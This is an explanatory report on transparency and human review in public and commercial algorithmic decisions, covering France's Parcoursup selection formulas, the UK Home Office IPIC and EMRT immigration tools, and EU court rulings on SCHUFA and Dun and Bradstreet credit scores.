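The Union nationale des étudiants de France (UNEF), a students' union, asked several universities for their local algorithms and source code. The University of the Antilles refused, and in February 2019 an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered it to hand them over. The court reasoned that the exemption limited only what applicants could obtain, so the union kept the ordinary right to see official documents.

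The Conseil d'État overturned this on 12 June 2019. It held that Parliament had meant to reserve access for applicants, and that each could learn only the criteria and methods used to assess their own application. Universities could still choose to publish their algorithms. The text that the minister had presented as satisfying Grosperrin therefore gave the public no right of access.

UNEF then challenged the constitutionality of the exemption itself, using its cases against the universities of La Réunion and Corsica, which had both refused its requests in November 2018. It relied on the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account for their administration. It also argued that rejected applicants could not challenge a decision effectively without this information. On 15 January 2020 the Conseil d'État found the question about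 the right to an account serious enough to send to the Constitutional Council.

### The Constitutional Council's reasoning

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) accepted the union's argument that the Declaration protects a right of access to administrative documents. Parliament may limit that right in the public interest, but not disproportionately. The Conseil therefore had to identify the interest that secrecy served and decide whether the exemption was disproportionate.

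The Constitutional Council held that secrecy serves the public interest by protecting the independence of the committees and the authority of their decisions. It accepted Parliament's view that, when a committee uses an algorithm, choosing the criteria and methods cannot be separated from assessing each application. The argument depends on this step, because if the two can be separated, a formula is simply a rule, and public bodies normally publish their rules.

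The Council then considered whether the limits were proportionate, and gave weight to the fact that the procedure is not fully automated. Institutions do not have to use software, and those that do may not base a decision on it alone, because the committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits. These are legal requirements, which the Council's commentary takes from the wording of the education code. The commentary does not rely on evidence about how committees work, although it cites the auditors' finding, published five weeks earlier, that committees were working in an increasingly automated way.

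Before applying, applicants could also see what knowledge and skills a programme expected and the general criteria it would use. After a refusal, they had a month to ask how the committee had weighted those criteria and why it had turned them down. The answer could include the criteria that the software had applied. In the example above, the university could tell Karim exactly why it refused him: he scored 13.4, the last successful applicant scored 13.5, and French counted for more than history. But if nobody had read his file, the university could not honestly offer him a teacher's judgement of it.

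Only applicants had this right. The Council found that denying everyone else all information about the criteria once the selection was over would be disproportionate. The exemption was therefore constitutional only if institutions still had to publish the criteria they had used and specify "to what extent" they had used algorithms, if they had used any. They could do so in a report, and they had to respect applicants' privacy.

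The Council did not strike down the exemption UNEF had challenged, and it rejected UNEF's complaint about legal remedies because applicants can still challenge a refusal in court. But its decision created a duty that applies even if nobody makes a request. The decision did not require institutions to publish code, and it left open how to measure the extent of use and who would check the result.

A report published after the selection comes too late to help that year's applicants. It can help the next year's applicants if the committee keeps the same criteria, and the auditors found that settings had hardly changed between 2018 and 2019.

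### Whether setting a formula is deliberation

UNEF denied that the secrecy of deliberations could justify hiding an algorithm's rules. The Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, had made this argument most fully in January 2019. He reasoned that publishing the criteria and the method of applying them does not reveal what a committee thought of any particular candidate. In the example, anyone could know that French counted for 4 without learning what the teachers thought of Karim's file.

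Two legal scholars, Alexandre Lallet and Pearl Nguyen Duy, had criticised the 2016 ruling on examinations for similar reasons. They could not see how releasing a jury's criteria after the results would harm its independence. They also thought secrecy was unfair, because well-connected candidates find out the criteria anyway.

The Council's view is easiest to defend when a committee adjusts its formula while looking at the files. If members lower the coefficient for mathematics because several promising applicants did badly in it, the new coefficient reflects a judgement about those people. Members might also argue less freely if they expected to defend every adjustment in public. But this is a reason to keep only the discussion secret, and the result could still be published, as a jury announces its verdict after deliberating in private. Coefficients that stay the same from year to year are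 also hard to see as judgements about particular applicants.

The Cour des comptes questioned whether admissions committees were comparable to juries at all. A jury consists of teachers and makes the final decision, whereas an admissions committee may include administrative staff and only proposes a provisional ranking to the head of the institution. The auditors also found that committee members deliberated when they set the coefficients, but could then discuss no files at all, or only a few special ones, such as those with missing marks.

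This finding is a problem for the defenders of secrecy. If setting the coefficients is the deliberation, then committees in such programmes do not deliberate about most of the applicants, although the law was supposed to guarantee that they would. If only discussion of individual applicants counts as deliberation, the formula is not part of it and the committee could publish it.

Sports science had already published its formula. In 2018 the deans of its faculties agreed on a common scoring system for the whole country and put it online, with the points for each school subject. The auditors were surprised by how little comment this attracted. It shows that a large and popular subject can select students with a public formula. It doesn't prove that publication is harmless to independence, since faculties that adopt a national formula have already given up some of theirs. Most of the teachers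 the auditors met favoured greater openness.

### Whether teachers or software do the ranking

According to the Cour des comptes, rankings were "increasingly automated" by 2019, and people intervened only marginally in programmes with thousands of applications. A third of programmes used the ministry's spreadsheet that year, but these accounted for two-thirds of applicants. The ethics committee reported that half of all programmes used it that year.

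The auditors also reported that the number of applicants who received automatic bonus points rose from 148,477 in 2017 to 462,015 in 2019. Some of that increase probably came from the change of system, because ordinary degrees had no ranking committees until 2018. The increase is therefore weaker evidence that established committees were relying more on software.

The auditors' most detailed evidence came from a statistical model, which they trained on the preliminary rankings of 2019 to estimate how much each of 56 applicant characteristics had influenced the result. At one heavily oversubscribed law degree in Paris, marks and the school's assessment accounted for 90% of the ranking and the motivation letter for nothing. Criteria that software can easily apply accounted for 97%. The auditors concluded that the ranking was almost certainly fully automated, though they could not be sure. At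 a selective preparatory class, the letter accounted for 30%. Of 191 oversubscribed ordinary degrees, only one, in sociology, gave the letter substantial weight.

These results are better evidence that the letters did not affect the ranking than that nobody read them. A teacher who read every file but ranked only by marks would produce the same ranking as the spreadsheet. The figure of 30% is also rough, because the model was less precise for the preparatory class (a score of 51) than for the law degree (82).

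The model also showed that committees for up to a fifth of the most oversubscribed ordinary degrees considered which school an applicant had attended, a criterion missing from the published expectations. The ministry's spreadsheet does not include this criterion, but committees can add it afterwards. The president of one Paris university said that he had used it to avoid penalising pupils from schools that mark severely. The Defender of Rights warned that using it could amount to discrimination. The ministry denied that the practice existed.

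University presidents sided with the selection committees when the auditors' report came out, and the CPU's *Rapport de la Cour des comptes sur la loi ORE* (2020) reaffirmed their confidence in the teaching teams. The ethics committee had already objected to the term "local algorithms". It wrote in January 2020 that selection committees had sorted applicants with spreadsheets for as long as spreadsheets had existed, and that the preliminary ranking only set the order in which members examined the files and helped them deliberate.

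The ministry has consistently said that teachers decide. In November 2020, it replied to Pinel's parliamentary question, *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, that the software was only an aid and that the Constitutional Council had rejected the auditors' analysis, but the Council had ruled on whether secrecy was lawful, not on how many files people read. The ministry went further in February 2024, when it replied to Villedieu (2023), *Question N° 11371*, that committees examine every file before ranking it and that teachers, not an algorithm, make the offers.

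Neither answer included figures on what committees do. The law requires them to examine each file, but that does not show that they all comply. The CNIL had accepted the system as lawful on the assumption that people always took part, which matters under the European rules on solely automated decisions. But one of its officials told senators in 2019 that it could not be completely certain of this and had no means of checking every institution.

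Better evidence should exist, because the ministry's spreadsheet records manual changes. Researchers could compare the preliminary and final rankings to count how many applicants a committee moved and how many gained or lost an offer as a result. This would show how often committees overrode the preliminary ranking, but not whether they left the rest unchanged out of agreement or deference. Still, a programme that made no changes among 3,000 applicants would need to explain why.

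When the Cour des comptes asked the ministry to give researchers these data, the ministry replied that it only held them on behalf of the institutions and could not share them without the institutions' instructions. The auditors disagreed, noting that the ministry's own order creating a research database listed two of the three types of data. The ministry also refused to require institutions to publish their local formulas, because it feared people would conclude that software alone made the decisions. It could have answered that concern by publishing the number of manual changes alongside each formula.

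### The reports since 2020

The ministry expected institutions to produce their first reports in 2020, and a decree of February 2021 made it compulsory to publish them on Parcoursup. By February 2024, the ministry counted more than 11,000 reports a year. The Académie de Lille, the education authority for the Lille area, told programmes that their reports on the 2025 selection would appear on the platform in December, in time for the next applicants. It said institutions should also publish them on their own websites. It asked programmes to enter their reports on the 2026 selection from 1 September (Académie de Lille, 2026).

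Applicants now get more information in advance than the Council required. Since 2023, each programme's page has shown how much weight the committee gives to different groups of criteria. Applicants can also see who received offers in earlier years. One popular law degree, for example, "rarely" made offers to people with an average of 12 out of 20. Applicants can use this information to estimate their chances, but not to find out whether a teacher will read their file.

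Some programmes do not submit the report required of them. Roussel and colleagues found that 73% of the programmes that took part in 2025 had supplied a report on the previous year, while 12% had not and gave no explanation. The other 15% were either new or apprenticeships that do not assess applications. If these are excluded, about one programme in seven had failed to report. The reports also varied in detail. Selective programmes' reports did not give the simple criteria for rejecting applicants, although the ministry's instructions explicitly ask for them. The committee has made recommendations on this subject for eight years.

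It is still unclear how much institutions use algorithms nationally, even though the Council specifically told them to disclose this. The ethics committee counted how many programmes had published a report, but not how many had used software or what difference it had made. Nobody else appears to have compiled this information. The best national figures are still those for 2019, before institutions had a duty to disclose.

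A compilation might not reveal much, because the decision lets each programme choose how to describe how much it relied on software. If a committee changed 60 of the software's 3,000 scores, the programme could report that people had changed 2% of them, or just that it had used a decision aid.

Nobody systematically checks the answers. According to Roussel and colleagues, the committees are responsible for making sure that the criteria they display match the ones they use. Parliament can ask questions, but these can lapse. In *Opacité et caractère arbitraire des algorithmes de la plateforme Parcoursup*, Valentin asked in June 2021 whether the ministry would publish the local algorithms, and her question lapsed a year later when the parliamentary term ended. An applicant or a union can challenge a refusal to release a document in court, but they have to pursue institutions one at a time.

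In April 2026 the ethics committee recommended penalties for programmes that fail to report. The committee is not a hostile critic; in the title of the first chapter of its previous report, *7e rapport annuel au Parlement*, Roussel, Blaise and colleagues (2025) complained of "simplistic" interpretations of algorithms and transparency. Penalties would probably lead more programmes to report, but the reports might not be accurate.

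The motivation letter would make a good test of whether the published weights are accurate. It was compulsory until 2024, and more than 70% of programmes still ask for one. The auditors found that it hardly ever counted in 2019. A programme's page now shows how much weight the committee says it gives to motivation, and the auditors' method could estimate the actual weight. If the two figures differed, applicants would at least know whether the letter was worth writing.

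## The Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for action

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is software that recommends which migrants' cases Home Office enforcement staff should look at next and what action they should consider. The Home Office withholds IPIC's rules because it believes people could use them to avoid enforcement, whereas the French selection committees keep their formulas secret to protect their deliberations. The Home Office also maintains that the tool only makes recommendations and that a person makes every decision. Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from documents the Home Office released under freedom of information law and from the regulator's ruling on what it could withhold.

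### From rules to a list of recommended actions

Home Office staff write the tool's rules, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces the department's account of how the rules work. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and recommends the next immigration action to consider. The rule first searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software returns them in order of importance. An official accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. To carry out an accepted action, staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

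The real conditions are secret, so this example uses an invented rule. Suppose the rule selects people whose applications have failed, who have no appeal pending and who hold a valid passport, and recommends that an official consider removing them from the country. It selects 2,000 people. A manager limits the list to one region, which leaves 300, and the software puts those who have been without status longest at the top. An official opens the first record, sees that the person is seriously ill, and rejects the recommendation.

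Privacy International, the London charity that has investigated the tool, calls it AI in *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024). The Home Office says IPIC "is not trained", which would make it closer to a database filter than to a model that learns from past cases. If so, the Home Office could state exactly which conditions put a person on the list, but has chosen not to.

Simple rules still give wrong results when the records are wrong. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which the Home Office had listed people with an incorrect name, photograph or immigration status. A rule that selects people without permission to stay will also select anyone whose permission is missing from the database. IPIC processes records on detention, health and vulnerability, as well as GPS tag data for people on electronic monitoring. The Home Office says it checks its data and rules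 every year using a random sample.

### Accepting takes less work than rejecting

The training materials that Privacy International obtained require officials to explain why they reject a recommendation from the tool, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The charity argues that this design pushes them towards accepting recommendations, especially when they face targets and backlogs.

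The Home Office told the regulator that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. That does not answer the objection, because a target for the number of cases processed would be enough to make accepting, the quicker option, attractive. Suppose an official gets 100 recommendations a day, considers 30 unsuitable and needs two minutes to explain each rejection. Accepting those 30 would save the official an hour.

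Explanations of rejections are useful because, if officials keep turning down one rule's recommendations on the same ground, the people who write the rules can correct it. But a migrant facing detention or removal needs to know why an official accepted a recommendation, and the screen does not prompt officials to explain acceptances. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, said in a statement published by Privacy International (2025) that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. He also complained that Home Office records lack detail when officials have used the tool. The duty to explain, which Bovens makes central to accountability, therefore falls only on officials who decide against enforcement action.

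The time limits are weaker evidence of a push towards acceptance. Officials have longer to change a rejection of the software's recommendation to an acceptance than to do the reverse, but an unsure official might prefer to reject because that answer is easier to change. The Home Office may also have a practical reason to fix acceptances early, if staff start acting on them.

Unequal effort can raise the effective share even though the formal share stays at zero. Suppose officials read the same 1,000 files under three different arrangements, and that every acceptance leads to action:

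| What officials see | Actions taken | Net increase over no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 650 | none |
| A recommendation, with a reason required for either answer | 700 | 50 (5%) |
| A recommendation, with a reason required only for rejecting | 780 | 130 (13%) |

A person opens all 1,000 files under every arrangement, so the formal share is always zero. The recommendation alone adds 50 actions, so the effective share is at least 5% under the second arrangement. The unequal effort adds another 80, which raises the minimum to 13% under the third. The extra step in the casework system might reduce the effect. If officials reconsidered at that step and dropped half of the 80 additional actions, the minimum would fall to 9%.

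The Home Office could test for this by giving a random group of officials a screen that asks for a short reason whichever answer they choose. If they accepted fewer recommendations than their colleagues, the unequal effort was raising acceptances. To learn which of the extra acceptances were mistakes, the Home Office would also need other officials to read a sample of the files without seeing the recommendations.

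Existing records could also help if they show whether officials accept more recommendations when the backlog grows, and how often they abandon an action after accepting it. The decision notice doesn't even include the acceptance rate. According to the Home Office's description, the annual check covers the data and the rules but not the officials' answers.

### A year of requests and refusals

Some documents about IPIC were already public by October 2023, including a 2021 assessment of its risks to privacy. On 18 October, someone asked the Home Office for the latest version of that assessment, the training materials and the information that caseworkers see with each recommendation. They also asked whether the department used IPIC for certain kinds of decision. The decision notice does not name the requester, but the dates and contents match Privacy International's account of its efforts.

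The Home Office replied on 3 November 2023 with a redacted assessment and some written answers. It refused to release the training materials or the information shown to caseworkers, relying on an exemption for material whose release would be likely to prejudice immigration controls. Its internal review upheld the refusal but was late, finishing on 20 March 2024. On 1 May, the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO.

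The Commissioner had to issue a formal notice to get the Home Office's arguments and a copy of the withheld material. The department complied on 1 October 2024 and, on the same day, sent the requester more of the privacy assessment, along with redacted user guides. It had therefore originally withheld more than it considered necessary eleven months later. The guides included instructions for handling recommendations, and learning that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation seems unlikely to help a migrant evade enforcement.

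On 11 November 2024 the Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could keep the remaining redactions. The department had to show only that disclosure "would be likely to" cause harm, a lower standard than showing that it would. The public interest in secrecy also had to outweigh the public interest in disclosure. The Commissioner read the withheld passages and decided both points in the Home Office's favour.

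The requester had argued that migrants cannot exercise their rights unless they understand how the Home Office processes their data. The ICO replied that this argument mainly concerned data protection, not the exemption, and that anyone can ask for a copy of their own data. But Privacy International found that the Home Office told migrants nothing about the algorithms, so few of them would know to ask.

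The ruling did not settle whether IPIC complies with data protection law, but it accepted, in almost exactly the Home Office's words, that the tool does not make automated decisions or use profiling. The requester, however, had complained in a final letter that the Home Office had not explained why it considers that the tool "constitutes profiling with a significant legal or other impact", which implies that the department had classed it that way somewhere. The notice quotes the letter but does not resolve the contradiction.

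### What officials use the tool for

The request covered applications to enter or stay in Britain, removal directions, and decisions on immigration bail and its conditions. The Home Office said it did not use IPIC for any of these. But Privacy International found that the training materials mentioned recommendations about the settlement scheme for European residents, bail conditions and "returns", the department's term for deportations. By August 2025, Privacy International had a longer list, including detention, voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and the denial of services.

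In October 2024, the Home Office responded to the apparent conflict by saying that the requester's list did not cover the full range of immigration casework and that it was right to answer the question literally. It added that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should prioritise, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The Commissioner agreed, and did not accept that the training guide indicated a broader use.

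The two accounts may be compatible. IPIC could recommend that an official consider returning someone, and the official could later issue removal directions (the formal instructions for the journey) without another recommendation from the software. The Home Office's answer would then be literally correct, but a migrant who read it would probably conclude that software had no part in removals. When an answer only rules out certain uses, the requester also has to guess at the others.

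The claim that IPIC only prioritises cases is also hard to reconcile with the Home Office's fuller description, in which the rules recommend an "immigration action" and officials decide whether it is appropriate. An official who receives a name and a proposed removal might look only for reasons not to go ahead, instead of working out what, if anything, to do, as they would have to with only a name.

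### Whether people could use the rules to evade enforcement

The Home Office argued that people who knew how it filters and ranks cases could make sure their own were "extremely low priority". It also argued that details of the filters could expose enforcement operations it had not made public. A list of the factors caseworkers consider, such as barriers affecting a person's case, would, it argued, show people how to avoid immigration control. It gave the Commissioner specific examples, which the notice omits because printing them would reveal the information in dispute.

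The requester replied that knowing what an algorithm recommends does not let people manipulate it, because they would also need to know details such as the weight of each factor and be able to control those factors. Privacy International similarly called it illogical to suggest that anyone could game the system with high-level information about its recommendations.

This is a convincing argument for publishing the actions that IPIC can recommend, because knowing that voluntary departure is one of them does not help anyone avoid that recommendation. It is a less convincing argument for publishing the rules. Weights matter in a model that adds up many factors, but a written rule can exclude someone because of a single condition. Anyone who learned the invented rule above would know that people without a valid passport do not appear on the list, and might be tempted to get rid of their own.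 Conditions that people cannot change, such as age, would not create this temptation.

The argument about unannounced operations is plausible too, but it weakens once an operation is over, unless the Home Office plans to repeat it.

The Home Office says the same factors count whether IPIC or a member of staff selects a case. If so, it is concerned with protecting its enforcement priorities, which it would need to do even without the software. That concern does not justify withholding facts about the software that would not reveal those priorities, such as how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations.

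### Whether the Home Office's two claims are consistent

The Home Office's claim that IPIC only makes recommendations is consistent with its claim that the details must stay secret. Police can have good reason to keep patrol routes secret even though a patrol does not determine anyone's guilt. Similarly, people may benefit from evading a tool that only directs officials' attention.

However, the case for secrecy depends on the recommendations affecting who faces enforcement. The Home Office told the Commissioner that someone who obtained a very low priority would be "effectively evading lawful enforcement action". That is true only if officials rarely reach low-priority cases and rarely find them by other means. The department also said that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next record to consider, so they probably do little searching themselves. The software may therefore determine,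 at least for a time, whether people far down the list or not on it face enforcement at all.

The Home Office's assurance that a person reviews the recommendations does not cover these people. It applies when the department makes a decision that would affect a migrant, and officials make no decision about a case they never open. If officials in the invented example deal with only 100 of the 300 people on the list, no one has judged that the other 200 should be left alone. The formal share is still zero because the software has not closed their files.

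The Home Office says that prioritising a case moves it "towards some form of conclusion", so a low priority could prolong the wait for migrants who want their cases concluded, though many would be glad to be left alone.

The two claims are therefore consistent only if a tool that "recommends" can still have considerable influence. The Home Office could coherently say that IPIC strongly affects who faces enforcement, that people make the final decisions and that publishing the rules would help some migrants get around them. But because outsiders cannot examine the rules, it would then have more reason to publish evidence of how carefully officials review the recommendations.

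The visa-sorting tool that the Home Office withdrew in 2020 shows the limits of the argument about evasion. The Home Office had defended that tool in a similar way, while critics called it "speedy boarding for white people", according to an article on the immigration law website EIN (2025). One criterion was nationality, which applicants could not change to get a better rating, so disclosing it exposed the Home Office to a legal challenge but gave applicants little opportunity to game the system.

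### The complaint of August 2025 and the electronic monitoring tool

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). It supported the complaint with freedom of information disclosures and evidence from two firms of solicitors and the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Privacy International alleged that the Home Office does not give migrants adequate information about either tool, lacks a clear legal basis for the processing and reuses data for incompatible purposes. It also alleged that human review is inadequate and that some decisions may be solely automated. Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools.

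The last allegation looks stronger for EMRT than for IPIC. Every three months, the Home Office reviews whether people on immigration bail should remain under GPS monitoring. Privacy International says officials enter information about a person into the tool, which produces a "harm score". The score can set the minimum time that the person must wear an ankle tag before moving to a handheld device, which requires fingerprints several times a day. It also appears to determine the total time on both devices. Officials seem only to enter the information and check whether the minimum time has passed.

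If that description is right, the official who carries out the review has much less to decide than one who considers an IPIC recommendation. Knowing whether officials can shorten the period when someone's circumstances change, and how often they do, would help to test this. Officials may also exercise some judgement when they enter the information, but the person wearing the tag would need to know what the officials entered to dispute it.

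The Home Office used EMRT for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International estimates that the two tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

EMRT also shows how little the Home Office's literal answers revealed. In November 2023 the department said it did not use IPIC to decide bail conditions. That same year it was using EMRT to review who should keep a GPS tag, which is a bail condition. The requester had asked only about IPIC, so the answer did not reveal this.

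### Meaningful human involvement in British law

The complaint relies on Article 22(1) of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European data protection regulation. When Privacy International complained, that article restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with rules that Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* calls more flexible. The section is in force, and Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's table of the Act's provisions, gives the start date as 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*.

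Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not set a minimum reading time or specify how often reviewers must disagree with the software, but it allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

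The reference to profiling makes the unresolved contradiction in the decision notice more important. The UK GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health or behaviour. EMRT's harm score seems to fit that definition. A rule that ranks people by vulnerability might also fit it, but a rule that finds expired visas probably does not.

Organisations can now make many solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it. Littler's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that significant decisions remain more tightly restricted if they are based even partly on special category data, a legal class of sensitive information that includes health data. IPIC processes health data, so this restriction could apply to its recommendations if the health data contributed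 to the decision and officials were not meaningfully involved.

An official is meaningfully involved if they read the file, consider the recommendation and feel free to reject it. An official who accepts 30 doubtful recommendations to save an hour is not meaningfully involved, even if they follow the same manual and click the same button. The Home Office could therefore comply with the law in some cases and break it in others. The ICO found the same was possible with the hiring manager who barely glances at candidates rated red. The user guides alone don't show how often each happens.

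The law may offer less protection to people whom IPIC ranks too low for anyone to consider. The ICO treats it as a decision when a job applicant is rejected without anyone reading the application, but a migrant whose case nobody reads may remain in the same position. The Home Office could then argue that it has not yet decided anything about them.

### The state of the complaint

Computer Weekly reported that the Information Commissioner was investigating Privacy International's claims. The charity's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome as of 30 May 2026.

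The charity had earlier complained, successfully, about the GPS tags themselves. The ICO began discussions with the Home Office in August 2022 about a pilot scheme to tag up to 600 migrants. In March 2024, about 19 months later, it issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the department had not sufficiently assessed the privacy risks (ICO, 2024). The new complaint makes a similar allegation and suggests that the Home Office may never have assessed the privacy risks of EMRT. If the ICO took 19 months again, it would reach a decision around March 2027.

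The British government has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies can describe their algorithmic tools and why they use them. Privacy International urged the Home Office to use it in October 2024, but the Home Office does not appear to have published a record for IPIC. Such a record could show which actions IPIC recommends and how often officials accept them, without disclosing any of the conditions in its rules.

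## When a score counts as the decision: German credit scores and the Austrian job service

The Home Office's assurance that a person makes every decision matters legally because British law distinguishes decisions made by people from fully automated ones. Britain took this distinction from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, also relied on it, arguing that it only supplies scores and that its customers decide whom to deal with. Austria's public job service similarly argued that its advisers would assess job seekers and that its software would only inform them. In both cases, courts had to consider how heavily people can rely on a score before the score itself becomes the decision.

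### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 also requires the organisation to give people subject to these decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask for it.

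These duties all depend on the word "solely". Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 loan applications a year and no one looks at them. The lender needs one of the three exceptions, and must explain its refusals to anyone who asks. Now suppose the lender pays a clerk to open each refusal and confirm it, which takes 30 seconds. This adds about 17 hours of work a year, compared with 500 hours if each review took 15 minutes, and the lender can then say that a person makes every decision and that Article 22 does not apply. The 2,000 applicants probably get the same answers as before, but they lose the right to an explanation.

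A regulator who knew that the clerk spent only 30 seconds would not accept the review, just as the ICO did not accept the hiring manager's glance at red candidates. But someone would have to discover this, and the applicant sees only a letter saying that a member of staff reviewed the case. A lender that openly automates its refusals therefore takes on more duties than a competitor with a token reviewer. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since it applies only if the software's output influences the decision enough. Limiting the rules to automated decisions does give institutions a reason to employ real reviewers, but token reviewers cost less and outsiders can't tell the difference.

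Lawyers advise their clients with this boundary in mind. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a bank that treats a low score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22. To avoid this, the bank must be able to show that the score played only a supporting part in a holistic assessment, possibly with documented human involvement. A bank could follow this advice by changing how its staff make decisions or only how they document them.

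### The gap between the bank and the credit bureau

SCHUFA collects financial data on people and companies in Germany. It estimates how likely someone is to pay by comparing them with groups of people who had similar data in the past (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The data include date of birth, gender, number of addresses, past defaults, recent applications for credit, current borrowing and length of credit history. SCHUFA sometimes also uses the address itself.

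The leading case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the data behind the score and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court observed that a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile, and referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

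Blasek (2025) described the position of such an applicant in a conference talk. The bank tells the applicant nothing about how the score was produced, and it does not have to explain the logic because it has made no automated decision of its own. The credit bureau provides only general information about scoring. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to ping-pong and calls it organised irresponsibility. In Bovens's terms, neither of the two actors has to explain the outcome.

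On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the credit bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had computed the score. Under the ruling, the bureau is accountable for its method and may compute such a score only if one of the three exceptions applies.

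This moves the law away from the formal share, because a score can count as the decision even when a bank officer signs every refusal and software closes no file. But the test does not measure the effective share either. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and its officers refuse the 200 whose score is below a fixed minimum. Without the score, they would still have refused 170 of those 200 because of low income, and accepted everyone else. The score changed 30 outcomes, an effective share of 3%, but the officers drew strongly on it in all 200 refusals. Because the Court asks how the bank reached its decision, the 170 have as good a claim to an explanation as the 30. They would learn the reason the bank used, though it might not help them get a loan.

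The ruling left national courts to decide how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. It did not presume that banks generally rely on scores that strongly, so each applicant's case would depend on the facts.

### Explaining a score without handing over the formula

Another case, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned what an applicant can find out when a score does count as a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun and Bradstreet, in an automated credit assessment, had rated her ability to pay as too low. She asked how Dun and Bradstreet had arrived at that rating, and it pleaded trade secrecy.

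On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just send a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, that the customer cannot follow. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

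Suppose someone has applied for credit five times in a year and has a score of 88. The credit bureau could tell them that two applications would have given a score of 91, and that a missed payment three years ago lowered the score by another four points. The applicant could then check both facts, and correct them if they were wrong, without learning the formula.

The applicant would also not know whether a score of 91 would have been enough, because the bank sets the minimum and may set a different one for each product. Even a good explanation from the credit bureau covers only the score, so the applicant would need to learn the minimum from the bank. The SCHUFA ruling makes the bureau accountable for the score, but it does not by itself oblige a bank that denies making an automated decision to reveal its minimum.

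If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had generally done. A judge can therefore hold the company to account even if the applicant never sees the information, but the judge needs enough expertise to assess a scoring model.

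The approach also cast doubt on a German precedent. According to Blasek, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2014, under the previous data protection law, that SCHUFA's formula, the weights of its elements and the make-up of its comparison groups were trade secrets that outweighed the applicant's interest in transparency.

### How German courts split over proof

Lower courts in Germany mostly accepted that SCHUFA's score played a determining role, as PayTechLaw recounts:

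- In May 2024, the regional court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of such a role was enough.
- In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg found that the score was clearly a determining criterion, relying on its commercial use and on letters from banks. It prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by exclusively automated means, and awarded €1,000 in damages.
- In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed a determining role from SCHUFA's central position in the credit market and the fact that companies pay for its scores. SCHUFA could rebut the presumption but failed to. The claimant received €3,000 for several breaches.

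SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments. The higher regional courts in Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) took the opposite view in other cases. They required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision and dismissed claims without it.

The higher courts had a textual argument, because the Court of Justice had established no general presumption. They also pointed out that German consumer credit and banking law requires lenders to consider income, assets and collateral as well. That requirement gives more reason to doubt that a good score guarantees a loan than to doubt that a bad score prevents one. A bank that requires both a sufficient income and a score above 90 considers both factors for its borrowers, as the law demands, but an applicant with a score of 88 fails whatever they earn. The Bayreuth court noted that in highly automated mass business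 it would be very unusual for a lender to approve a loan despite a negative SCHUFA result, except perhaps for large loans where other factors carry more weight.

How much the lender has to consider is also less settled for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, which let shoppers defer payment. A person is least likely to look at the file in these cases.

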